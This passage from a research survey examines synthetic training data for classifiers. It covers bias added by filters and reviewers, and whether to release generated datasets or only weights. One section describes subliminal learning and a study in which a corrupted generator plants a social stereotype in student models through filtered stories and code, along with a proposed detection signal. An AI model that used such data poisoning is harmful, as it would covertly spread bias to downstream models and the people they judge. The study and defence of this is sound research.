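Adding the surviving texts to the real data modestly improved detection of condescending language but not of hate speech. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that safeguards in GPT-3 kept it from writing much hate speech. If so, filtering could remove the failed attempts but not supply the missing examples. They also mention errors in preparing some datasets, such as Spanish texts in HatEval, so the generator may not be the only cause.

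The filter also reduced the toxic share of the generated texts for the Davidson dataset from about half to 3.5%. This equally affects every text's odds of being classified as toxic, so the developer can correct it by giving toxic texts more weight in training.

This correction can't repair the damage done by a filter that keeps some groups within a category at higher rates than others. In the Bias in Bios experiment, a classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. If an agreement filter had the same recognition rates on generated surgeons, 10% of whom were women, women would make up 7.9% of those it kept. The filter would discard some correctly labelled biographies of women because it misclassified their profession, and these are the most useful examples for training the new classifier.

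### Human review

Liu and colleagues had two people review each of 118,724 generated pairs. The reviewers labelled each pair and could make small changes to it. They were told to discard a pair if it needed heavy revision or if someone could perceive it as offensive. Either reviewer could remove a pair, and about 91% of the pairs remained.

Reviewers also corrected labels. The prompts were split equally among pairs that agreed, contradicted each other or did neither, but reviewers labelled only 15% of the surviving pairs as contradictions. GPT-3 evidently often failed to reproduce that pattern, and keeping the requested labels would have introduced many errors.

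Liu and colleagues warn that reviewers may have missed harmful examples, especially ones with subtle biases, and they caution against fully automating dataset creation. Asking whether a text could offend someone also relies heavily on each reviewer's judgment, and reviewers may discard harmless texts because they mention a sensitive subject. Letting either reviewer veto a text increases any difference in how often texts about different groups are discarded. If each reviewer independently discards 10% of the texts about one group and 5% of those about another, together they discard 19% and about 10%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 9.

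### How a filter can add bias

Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated surgeon biographies describe women, and a filter rejects 40% of the women's biographies and 5% of the men's. That leaves 60 women and 855 men, so the share of women falls from 10% to 6.6%. The filter rejects only 8.5% of the biographies overall, so a developer who recorded only that rate would have little reason to worry.

In general, filtering multiplies the odds that a surgeon in the dataset is a woman by

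(share of women's biographies kept) / (share of men's biographies kept),

which here is 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. If the filter leaves the proportions among the nurses unchanged, at 98% women, the classifier labels a woman a surgeon only when the rest of her biography favours surgeon by about 15 to 1. Before filtering, the threshold was 9.8 to 1. The woman in the earlier example, whose biography favours surgeon 4 to 1, now has a 0.21 probability of being one, down from 0.29.

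A developer could also use rejection to restore the real proportions, but this would discard most of the data. To bring the surgeons from 10% to 30% women, the developer would have to keep all 100 women and discard 667 of the 900 men. For the nurses, the developer would keep all 20 men but only 80 of the 980 women. The proportions would then be right, but the classifier would still have only 20 male nurses to learn from.

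### Filters that remove some groups more often

Researchers have measured unequal rejection mostly in the web text used to train language models, because developers routinely filter it for toxicity and quality. A developer could apply the same filters to generated biographies, although the rejection rates would probably differ.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of web pages that mentioned about 128,000 people on average, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. One filter, a widely used list of mostly sexual words, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. All five of the filters aimed at harmful language removed a larger share of the mentions of Western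 women than of Western men, though for one of them the gap was small (0.13% against 0.11%).

These filters removed so little text that they barely changed the overall proportions. By Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts, the word list lowered women's share of all mentions from about 21.5% to 21.2%. A quality filter, which kept pages resembling those that Reddit users had recommended, raised women's share to about 24.7%, because it removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. The quality filter also kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful. A developer who audits only the toxicity filter could therefore miss the larger shift caused by the quality filter.

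The differences can be much larger for smaller groups. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen what a chatbot receives or writes, in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. The same list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails, flagged 38.1% and 21.5%. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged slightly more of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. All these rates come from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are far higher than they would be for ordinary text.

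Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and decide which to remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. Two readers are too few to settle what counts as harmful, and the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails gave different results. Still, a developer could easily run the same check on a hundred rejected biographies from each group.

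Filters also affect dialects unequally. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, compared 16 filters on web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, and 13 were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. By their counts for C4, a large collection of web pages, its block list removed about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37% of those in African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604).

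These figures depend on a program that makes many mistakes in identifying the dialect. When native speakers read samples of the texts it picked out, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Part of the 37% may therefore reflect how the block list treats pages about hip hop rather than the dialect. The list did partly work, since the speakers judged fewer of the remaining texts inappropriate or stereotyped, but they thought about a quarter of those texts still reinforced stereotypes.

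*Not Safe for All* (2026), which deals with filters for image generators, describes three ways a developer can try to reduce the difference when training a filter. The developer can use training data with equal amounts of each dialect, although such data are scarce. The developer can also minimise the error for the group with the worst results, or leave the dataset as it is and draw equally from every group at each training step. The last two methods still need some examples from every group.

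### Traits that pass through filtered text

All the rules above apply to one text at a time. Research on subliminal learning suggests that a model can also pick up a trait from texts in which no reader could find it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell one language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

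One proposed explanation is that a model can't make one token more likely without also making some unrelated tokens more likely. A preference for cats would then slightly change which numbers the teacher writes, and learning those numbers would push the student towards cats. Other researchers traced the effect to the tokens at which the teacher and the student would predict differently. When they left those tokens out of training, the effect disappeared.

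Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. It was weak when there were very few or very many added weights, and it vanished when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues could not inspect OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the original experiment reliably found the effect, so their explanation may not cover every case.

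Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* whether someone could deliberately pass on a social stereotype this way. They used a corrupted generator to write stories and computer code, and removed every text that mentioned the targeted group, even indirectly. They then fine-tuned other language models on the remaining texts and tested them with questions whose only correct answer was "unknown". The average stereotype score of the three main models, where higher means more stereotyped answers, rose by 16 to 25 points after training on stories and by 3 to 16 points after training on code. These are the highest values reached during training, so they overstate the typical effect. Mathematical texts had practically no effect, perhaps because they leave little freedom in what to write.

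The effect required a corrupted generator and was much stronger when the generator and the student came from the same model family. With an ordinary generator, training on the stories or code lowered the stereotype score by 3 to 8 points. A developer who generates biographies with an unaltered model and trains all the weights of a small classifier from another family does not meet these conditions, but neither group tested small classifiers.

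The two studies are also hard to reconcile. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Cho and colleagues found their largest average effect in a model from that family. Stories can convey much more than numbers, and some stereotyped content may have passed the filter because it didn't name the group. That would be ordinary bias inheritance, though this explains the results with code less convincingly.

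Cho and colleagues propose a screening signal that looks at the whole dataset. For each text, they calculate

w = log p(text | prompt and suspected stereotype) − log p(text | prompt),

which measures how much more likely the text becomes when the model also receives a sentence stating the stereotype. They repeat this with 20 neutral sentences of the same form, such as one about volcanoes. If the average w for the stereotype is more than three standard deviations above the average for the neutral sentences, they flag the dataset.

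The signal flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 25%. Detection ranged from all six datasets for a stereotype about religion to one of six for a stereotype about gender. The developer also has to name the suspected stereotype in advance and needs the probabilities from the model that wrote the texts. Scoring with a model from another family caused false alarms.

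### Generating more, editing, and writing against stereotypes

Rejecting samples can't add texts about missing groups, so the developer may need to generate more. Repeating the same prompt and filter would again give about 6.6% women among the surgeons. Asking for women and men separately, as with the attribute prompts described earlier, lets the developer compensate for the filter's uneven rejection. If the filter rejects 40% of the biographies of women and 5% of those of men, the developer has to generate 500 biographies of women and about 737 of men to end up with 300 and 700. Manoj and colleagues tried targeted generation on a small scale to counter religious bias in Hindi textbook passages, and concluded that it could work for larger collections.

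A generator may not produce the attributes it is asked for. *SynthBio* (Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2021) used a language model to write biographies of fictional people from lists of facts. It chose each person's gender at random from male, female and non-binary, so about a third of the biographies should have used "they", but only 9% mainly did.

People then edited the texts, correcting pronouns and deleting claims that the facts didn't support. In the finished dataset, 23% of the biographies mainly used "they". The editors had discarded 43% of the biographies as beyond repair, but that alone can't explain the increase, because the number that used "they" also rose, from about 750 to about 1,080. The editors must have changed the pronouns in hundreds of biographies. Rejecting every biography with the wrong pronouns would instead have removed most of the non-binary people from the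 dataset.

Editing is slow, however. It took about four minutes per biography, so editing the recruiting site's 2,000 would take roughly 130 hours. Discarding texts also upset the planned mix of nationalities, and Liu and colleagues note that people and places from Western countries remained overrepresented. Yuan and colleagues built the dataset to test models, so they did not measure what a classifier would learn from it.

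Some researchers generate text to counter stereotypes. In *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for sentences such as one about a cheerleader who is the best student in her calculus class. They trained small added layers in GPT-2 and BERT on sets of 500 sentences. Some sets targeted one kind of bias, which the researchers had to name beforehand, and others covered stereotypes in general.

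They measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% as the ideal. The table gives GPT-2's scores for race on two tests.

| Training text | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.90 | 59.69 |
| General sentences | 53.41 | 58.79 |
| Sentences about race | 47.35 | 55.04 |

The targeted sentences had the larger effect on both tests, but on StereoSet they pushed the model past the neutral score of 50, and it slightly preferred sentences that contradicted a stereotype. Han and colleagues report the whole drop as a 19.6% improvement, although the last 2.65 points moved the score away from 50. On CrowS-Pairs, the model still clearly preferred stereotypes after the same training, so a developer would have reason to add more sentences based on CrowS-Pairs but not based on StereoSet.

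The developer can more easily tell when to stop with biographies, because they can count the women among the surgeons before training. If the surgeons are 100 women and 900 men, adding 286 biographies of women would bring the women's share to the real 30%. If the developer kept adding them until women reached 80%, the classifier would mistake more female nurses for surgeons. With the nurses still at 98% women, it would label a woman a surgeon whenever the rest of her biography favoured surgeon over nurse by more than about 1.2 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 if women made up 30% of the surgeons.

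## Publishing the classifier's weights but not the generated data

The developer of the recruiting site's classifier could publish its weights and withhold the 2,000 generated biographies. Other people could then use the classifier without the generator's stereotypes or offensive sentences circulating as a dataset. Explicit advice to do this is hard to find, and the case for it is much stronger for offensive text than for bias.

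### The closest wording

The closest statement is a warning in the ethics section of *GPT3Mix* (2021) that GPT-3 can introduce bias and toxic language even if the real examples in its prompt contain neither. The method gives GPT-3 a few real examples and has it write a new one, along with a probability for each label. With only 0.1% of the usual training data, adding these texts raised BERT's average accuracy from 58.4% to 69.2%. Using generated texts as the examples for another round could amplify the bias. *GPT3Mix* suggests using a debiased generator, suppressing offensive words during sampling, or having people remove biased texts.

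They add that developers can minimise the ethical problems by using the method only for "discriminators" (classifiers), where "the augmented samples are removed once the training process is complete". For datasets meant for general use, they still consider bias a concern and recommend existing debiasing methods.

This advice is to delete the generated texts and doesn't mention publishing weights. Deleting the texts leaves the classifier as biased as it was, so the advice doesn't imply that the classifier is safe to share. In this method, GPT-3's bias can reach the classifier by two routes, because GPT-3 supplies both the texts and the label probabilities.

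*Data Augmentation for Intent Classification with Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2022), a paper about sorting requests to chatbots, cites GPT3Mix on social bias and toxic content but not on removing samples. It describes human inspection as the most reliable remedy and also suggests debiasing the generator before use.

### Warnings without advice on release

In the limitations and impact section of the first version of the GAL paper, from 2021, He and colleagues report that the text they generated with GPT-2 included fake news and offensive sentences. They warn that this text might bias the classifier or reveal some of GPT-2's pre-training data. Either risk could be a reason to withhold the data, but they give no advice about release.

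A later version, retitled *NLP with Synthetic Text*, has no such section between its conclusion and its references. Its appendix includes some generated examples, one of which falsely calls Nicolas Sarkozy, a former president of France, a "former dictator". The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so a false statement can still be a useful training example. Publishing it in a dataset is riskier, because a later user might treat the dataset as a source of facts.

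In the ethics statement for their method, SuperGen, Meng et al. also mention misinformation and harmful bias. They respond that they use existing generators rather than develop new ones, so developers can combine SuperGen with any technique for reducing or correcting bias. Unlike He et al., who described faults in their own generated text, Meng et al. leave the problem to other methods.

Other papers have even less on the subject. *ZeroGen* (2022) used GPT-2 to write entire training sets for small classifiers. It has no ethics section between its conclusion and its references, and the limitations it lists are sensitivity to the prompt and wrong labels. *UniGen* (2024) warns in its ethics statement that generated sentences may be biased and offend readers, and adds that they don't reflect the researchers' views. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) relies on controlled generation and a manual check of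 the texts, and foresees no harm from its experiments.

None of these papers recommends publishing only the weights. If a paper's ethics section doesn't mention releasing the data, the researchers may still have released it.

### Researchers who held something back

Some researchers restrict access to generated text, but usually because the text itself is harmful. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeats an earlier study that used generated hate speech to test detectors, and promises not to redistribute the text beyond what others need to reproduce the work. *PersonaHate* aims to build training data for detectors. It says it will not offer an unrestricted tool for generating hate speech, and plans to remove sensitive parts of its prompts where necessary.

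A developer might also withhold the data for reasons unrelated to bias. For example, the generated texts might let readers reconstruct confidential material that the generator was trained on.

Discarding generated text is not always a precaution. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021) used an agreement filter to discard about two-thirds of the texts that GPT-2 had generated as hate speech. They intended the filter to make the remaining dataset more hateful, and it did.

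Other researchers release their generated data. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) announces the release of its generated data, code and fine-tuned models under one licence, and *ToxiCraft* (2024) released its generated datasets with warnings.

General guidance doesn't favour weights over data either. One checklist for machine-learning papers, included in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), has a question about safeguards for "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". *IMAGIC-500* (2025) answers the same question by stating that its synthetic dataset "poses no such risks". That may be true of its data, which describe an imaginary country, but a collection of hate speech isn't safe just because it is synthetic.

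*The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (2024) encourages researchers to release weights. But it advises them to treat weights as carefully as clinical datasets, using secure repositories and agreements that restrict access.

### Reuse for other purposes

One argument for withholding the biographies is that someone may use them for a purpose the developer never considered, such as training a model to rank job applicants. *It is Time to Develop an Auditing Framework* (2024) makes the general point that training a model on biased generated text passes the bias to that model.

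*LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024) argues that its generated dataset is large enough for experiments but too small for any major machine-learning project to which its biases could transfer. This is plausible for training a large language model from scratch, but fine-tuning takes far less data. In the bias-inheritance experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues, accuracy on women's biographies fell when only 180 of the 3,600 training biographies (5%) were generated.

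Withholding the biographies would prevent this kind of reuse, but people can reuse a classifier too. Suppose another company uses the published weights to label real biographies, and 100 of them describe women whose details, gender aside, favour surgeon over nurse by 4 to 1. If the proportions match the worked example's real data, 60 of these women are surgeons. The classifier fitted to the generated data labels all 100 as nurses. The company's new dataset has 60 wrong labels, and a search for machine-written text would not find them because people wrote every biography.

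People who have the texts can also correct them. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) did not evaluate social bias in its generated dataset, so it asks users to filter or debias the data as needed. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) advises users to check the generated texts and cautions against training a model only on such data. Someone who receives only a classifier can't follow any of this advice. They could fine-tune it on better data, but would first have to find out what was wrong with the classifier.

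### Offensive text

The argument for withholding the generated data is strongest when the texts themselves can hurt people. A hate-speech classifier returns a category or a probability, so publishing its weights doesn't give anyone a collection of insults to read or post.

Wullach and colleagues found that GPT-2's tweets included many hateful terms missing from the human-written data, such as "barbarians" and "deranged", so publishing the tweets would have added new abuse to what was already available. The new terms probably also helped the classifiers. Training with 240,000 generated texts, half of them hateful, raised the F1 for hate speech by an average of 3% to 13%, depending on the model, mainly because the classifiers missed fewer hateful texts. Users of such a classifier get this benefit without seeing the tweets.

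The usual reply is that anyone can generate similar text. Birkenmaier and colleagues accept that concerns about misuse of their synthetic data are valid, but argue that their study gives no one new access to existing methods. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* reports that obtaining hateful text required no sophisticated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

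PersonaHate also points out that the generators it used are already public. It describes its contribution as making this capability systematic, through filtering and labels from six judges. That contribution weakens the point about public generators somewhat, because a sorted and labelled collection would save a malicious user work. Withholding the collection won't stop a determined person, but it removes the easiest option.

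Publishing the classifier also carries risks. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) acknowledges that someone could in principle use its annotator-written hate-speech dataset, or the models trained on it, to train a generator of hate speech, but considers this unlikely. A classifier could help by picking out the most hateful of many generated texts, which is how Wullach and colleagues used theirs. If a website moderates posts with the published classifier, someone could also test rewrites of an abusive message on their own copy until the classifier accepts one.

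### Personal data

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text, so a generated biography could contain details about a real person. If the developer put private biographies in the prompt, the generator could also copy from those. Publishing the dataset would expose any such details.

*LLM-based Privacy Data Augmentation Guided by Knowledge Distillation with a Distribution Tutor* (2024), a study of medical text classification, states that its generated dataset contains no personally identifiable information about real users. A developer can't assume the same of every synthetic dataset. He and colleagues were concerned about GPT-2's pre-training text, which can contain personal details even if the developer never gives the generator a private record.

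A classifier that labels biographies as nurse or surgeon can't write out a biography, so its weights are safer to publish. Some risk remains because models often make more confident predictions on texts they were trained on. Someone who already has a text can sometimes use this to guess whether it was in the training set, an attack called membership inference. If the text is synthetic, knowing whether it was used usually reveals little about anyone.

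The risk is greater if the developer mixed in private human-written biographies. If half the training examples are synthetic, the other half describe real people, and withholding the generated data doesn't protect them. In that case, the clinical checklist's advice to restrict access to weights makes sense even for a classifier.

### Later training data

Published biographies may also end up in the training data of future language models. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023), a paper on generated images, calls it inevitable that developers will use generated data from the internet, deliberately or through automatic collection. Proskurina and colleagues call one of their repeated-training conditions "contaminated", and the gender gaps they measured show why this could matter.

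However, their models trained almost entirely on generated biographies after the first round, while the recruiting site's dataset would be a tiny part of a general training corpus. Its 2,000 biographies, at about 100 tokens each, come to 200,000 tokens, or one five-millionth of a trillion-token corpus.

The share could be much larger for a specialised model or a language with little text online. If a corpus contained only 2,000 human-written biographies in some language, adding 2,000 generated ones would bring the synthetic share of its biographies to 50%, above the 41% at which the prediction in the worked example flipped.

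Withholding the dataset prevents this, but so could gating its release or labelling it clearly so that other developers can exclude it. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* raises concerns about bias and privacy but still favours publishing generated datasets so that other people can test and criticise them.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

With only the weights, an outsider has to infer the skew from the classifier's predictions. The pronoun swap described earlier can do this if the outsider compares the odds of "surgeon" before and after changing "she" to "he". In the idealised setting of the worked example, the rest of the biography cancels out, and the odds increase by a factor of

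(men / women among surgeons) × (women / men among nurses).

This is (0.90/0.10) × (0.98/0.02) = 441 for the generated data and (0.70/0.30) × (0.80/0.20) = 9.3 for the real data. Under the classifier fitted to generated data, the woman whose biography favours surgeon 4 to 1 had a 0.29 probability of being a surgeon, while an otherwise identical man would have 0.99.

So an outsider can detect this bias without the dataset and compare it with the bias of a classifier trained on real biographies. But the test doesn't show which part of the dataset caused the bias. The factor would also be 441 if women made up 4.5% of the surgeons and men 4.5% of the nurses.

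With the dataset, the outsider can separate the causes. The generated factor is about 47 times the real one because the shortage of male nurses multiplies it by about 12 and the shortage of female surgeons by about 4. The developer should therefore start by adding male nurses, even though the gap in percentage points is slightly larger for female surgeons (20 points against 18).

An outsider also has to think of a test before running it. Someone reading the biographies might notice that all the female surgeons operate on children, but nothing in the weights would suggest checking for this. In a related point about GPT-2, OpenAI wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that biased outputs can help researchers detect sentiments in the training data. To help them, it also published a list of the top 1,000 sources of GPT-2's training text. A developer who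 withholds the biographies could at least publish counts by profession and gender.

### Whether prompts can replace the data

If outsiders have the generator and the prompts, they can make a similar dataset themselves. This weakens the case for withholding the data, because people who want biased text can get it anyway. It also weakens the objection that withholding prevents an audit, because auditors can estimate the bias from a batch they generate. If 10% of the surgeons in the developer's batch of 1,000 are women, another batch from the same prompt and settings will usually be within about 3 percentage points of that.

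But rerunning the prompts reproduces only the generator's raw output. In the study of chatbot requests, GPT-3 often confused similar categories. Only 33% of the sentences it wrote for the category "topping up by card" belonged there, according to an automatic checker that stood in for a human reviewer. The researchers also measured how much the classifier improved when this checker corrected the labels. The table gives accuracy (%) on four sets of requests for the largest GPT-3 model they tried.

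| Dataset | Few human examples | With generated texts | With corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 90.28 | 94.07 | 95.08 |
| SNIPS | 89.69 | 95.77 | 97.03 |
| HWU64 | 81.43 | 82.79 | 89.53 |
| Banking77 | 83.35 | 83.60 | 88.89 |

On HWU64 and Banking77, most of the gain came from the corrected labels. Someone with only the prompts would get the uncorrected texts. If they audited those texts, they could blame the developer for errors the checker had removed and miss errors or bias it had introduced.

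Sometimes there is no prompt to publish. Wullach and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on existing posts and generated text from an empty string. To recreate their data, other researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning or obtain the generator's weights.

### When weights are safer than data

Publishing only the weights makes most sense for a narrow classifier whose training texts are abusive or contain private details. A hate-speech detector fits this description, provided the developer has tested it on different groups and dialects and publishes the results. Those tests are needed even if the training data is withheld, because the detector may still treat some groups unfairly.

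The recruiting site's dataset is different because its bias is in the proportions rather than in any single text. If the developer has checked the texts for personal details, withholding the texts prevents little harm beyond unplanned reuse. Doing so also makes the bias harder to trace, while the published classifier continues to misjudge female surgeons and male nurses.

The argument for publishing weights fails if the model is a text generator. Wullach and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each dataset and category, so some copies specialised in hate speech. Anyone with the weights of such a copy could produce as much hate speech as they wanted, so withholding the original tweets would achieve very little. The medical study mentioned above raises a similar concern, that someone could use its text generator to write false medical reports.

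A generator can also pass on the bias of training data that its developer never published. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights but only a list of sources for its training text. He et al. still got fake news and offensive sentences from the model.

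## Publishing the generated data, openly or on request

Some researchers publish their generated data so that others can test and criticise it, or as a substitute for real texts that privacy or copyright rules prevent them from sharing. Not all of them let everyone download it. One group offered its texts on request but withheld its trained models.

### Images released for criticism

*Leaving Reality to Imagination* generated images by a method much like class-conditional generation of text. The researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They published the resulting 1.3 million training images and 50,000 test images, along with their code and models. They also published images from a version of Stable Diffusion that they had fine-tuned on ImageNet's photographs.

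Generating the main dataset took about ten days on five graphics processors, so publishing it saves other researchers time. The original researchers tested whether adding the images made classifiers better at recognising objects in sketches, paintings and unfamiliar settings. They did not examine fairness or privacy, although they warn that such generators can amplify stereotypes. Publishing the images lets others examine both. For example, ImageNet's categories include baseball players and bridegrooms, so anyone who downloads the images can see how the generator depicts them.

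Outsiders can also check the labels. In the researchers' survey, 20 people judged whether images showed the intended object. They said yes for 86% of the images generated from category names and 96% of the photographs, but they saw only about ten images of each kind. Anyone can now draw the far larger sample needed to estimate the label error rate across 1,000 categories.

The researchers also used the generated test images to compare existing classifiers. One trained on ImageNet's photographs scored 79.3% on real test images and 55.9% on generated ones. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scored higher on the generated images (71.9%) than on the real ones (68.3%). Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to interpret its prompts, which may make its images easier for CLIP to recognise. If so, a ranking based on these images would favour CLIP, much as a text classifier can score too high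 on a test set written by the model that generated its training data.

### Stories available on request

For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts from five language models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. Their 100 prompts asked for stories about everyday situations, such as a star student helping a struggling one, and didn't mention anyone's race, gender or sexual orientation. They collected the stories to measure the models' biases, not to train a classifier, but they also had to decide whether to release them.

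The stories contain many stereotypes. In those about one student helping another, a character called Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star student 364 times. Shieh and colleagues found other patterns by reading the stories. For example, 12 of the 13 mentions of "Inuit" were in stories about a sick patient. They published the stories as well as the counts, so a reader with different experience might notice more.

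Shieh and colleagues decided to share the stories so that other people could audit the models, but warned that some readers would find them upsetting. According to the documentation, applicants must contact the researchers and state their purpose before getting access. The researchers worried about automated systems that target people because of their race, gender or sexual orientation, and they cite a lawsuit over automated phone calls meant to intimidate Black voters before the 2020 US election.

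For the same reason, they withheld the model they had trained to extract each character's name and gender from a story. Sharing the stories but not the model is the reverse of publishing a classifier's weights and withholding its training data. It makes sense here because the stories describe fictional people, while the model could presumably also sort texts about real people.

Withholding the model gives limited protection, though. Shieh and colleagues made it by fine-tuning ChatGPT 3.5 on only 150 hand-labelled examples. The dataset includes the model's answers for the stories, and its documentation lists training a similar model as a possible use. Anyone with the dataset has more than enough material to build a substitute, so most of the protection depends on who gets access.

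### GPT-2's text before GPT-2 itself

In 2019 OpenAI published text generated by its largest GPT-2 model six months before it released the model. The company released four sizes of GPT-2 in stages because it was concerned that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse.

| Month in 2019 | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| February | The smallest model, with 124 million parameters |
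| May | The 355-million-parameter model, and samples of text from all four models |
| August | The 774-million-parameter model |
| November | The largest model, with about 1.5 billion parameters |

According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the GPT-2 samples were meant to help people and classifiers learn to recognise machine-written text, and to help researchers assess the model's biases. OpenAI published them with samples from WebText, the collection of web pages it had trained GPT-2 on. Together, they formed a partly synthetic classification dataset with unusually reliable labels, since OpenAI knew which texts its models had written.

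OpenAI used the dataset to train a simple detector based on single words and word pairs. On text sampled at a temperature of 1, the detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. When top-k sampling limited each choice to the 40 most likely tokens, those figures rose to 97% and 93%.

Later tests supported OpenAI's decision to include text from the unreleased models. Detectors trained on text from larger models also worked well on text from smaller ones, but those trained on text from smaller models did worse on text from larger ones. If OpenAI had published samples only from the models people could already download, outsiders would have been less prepared to detect text from the largest one.

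A fixed set of samples is also less dangerous than the model, because nobody can use it to generate a fake story about a particular person. But it is less useful for studying bias, because researchers can't try new prompts. OpenAI's own bias tests used prompts written for the purpose. OpenAI arranged for outside researchers to access the larger models through legal agreements, a secure interface, or both. One partner, the University of Oregon, was developing prompts to test GPT-2 for bias.

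OpenAI found little evidence that people were planning to misuse GPT-2, but it could not rule out misuse by governments and other well-resourced groups. It also could not control how long a model like its largest one would stay unavailable. While OpenAI was still withholding that model, another group built and published a similar one, partly to show that this was possible.

### Replacing texts that researchers cannot share

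Publishing synthetic text is especially useful when the developer can't publish the real text. Halterman gives the example of tweets. Because of Twitter's terms of use, researchers usually shared only tweet IDs, which others used to download the text again. This failed for tweets that had since disappeared. The share of missing tweets was usually below 5% but reached 33% for tweets about Brexit. Generated tweets avoid the problem because researchers can publish the text and labels together.

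Generated texts are somewhat less useful for training than real ones. Halterman trained models to find the names of weapons in tweets about the war in Ukraine. Matching the performance from 200 real tweets took about 300 generated ones, or 500 if the sampling settings were not tuned. By labelling another 100 tweets, a researcher gets a training set that other people can download, reuse and check.

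Generated text can still mention real people. One of Halterman's sample tweets attributes a statement to Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, and a generated news story attributes one to Tomislav Nikolić, a former president of Serbia. Both are public figures, so this is more a problem of false information than of privacy. But a generator fine-tuned on private messages could name private people. Halterman therefore advises that researchers who use synthetic text to protect privacy label it by hand, so that they can look for names and other sensitive details.

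Fine-tuning on real tweets can make the generated tweets resemble them more closely, which makes them a better replacement but also increases the risk that some are copies. A copied tweet still poses a privacy or copyright problem when it is labelled synthetic. The developer can search the generated tweets for long passages that also appear in the originals, but this won't find private facts that have been reworded.

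*Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection* (Casula, 2024) explores a similar replacement for abusive posts, in which researchers share an entirely synthetic dataset and keep the users' posts private. A language model can create such a dataset by rewriting each post. Casula discarded rewritten posts that were too similar to the originals, but even a post with very different wording could still describe an identifiable person.

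Rewriting also weakens users' control over their posts. If someone deletes a tweet, a researcher who has only its ID can no longer download it. But a rewritten version stays in the published dataset, and the user may never know it exists.

### Identity groups in the replacement data

A replacement dataset can protect individual users and still misrepresent the groups they write about. Casula fine-tuned GPT-2 on 500 or 2,000 posts from each of four datasets of offensive language, and generated more posts in four ways. She then ranked words by how strongly they were associated with the label "offensive", comparing how often each word occurred with the label to how often it would if the two were unrelated.

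Some words for identity groups rose sharply in the ranking. With one generation method, "woman" rose from 30th in one dataset's real posts to second in the generated posts. In another dataset, "women" rose from 98th to 11th. These are among the larger changes. Casula suggests that GPT-2 may have amplified biases it already had. By the formula for the best-fitting classifier, training on such posts makes the word "woman" stronger evidence that a post is offensive.

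To see whether this affected classifiers, Casula used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that reveal particular weaknesses in hate-speech detectors. The table gives accuracy (%) for classifiers that began with 500 human-written posts from Founta, one of the datasets. The third column is a control in which she repeated human-written posts instead of adding generated ones. The last column gives the range across the four generation methods.

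| Test sentences | Human-written posts only | Human-written posts repeated | With generated posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with a slur | 57 | 74 | 66–73 |
| Harmless, rejecting a hateful statement | 76 | 34 | 42–63 |
| Harmless, neutral about a group | 100 | 88 | 92–96 |
| Harmless, positive about a group | 100 | 84 | 91–95 |

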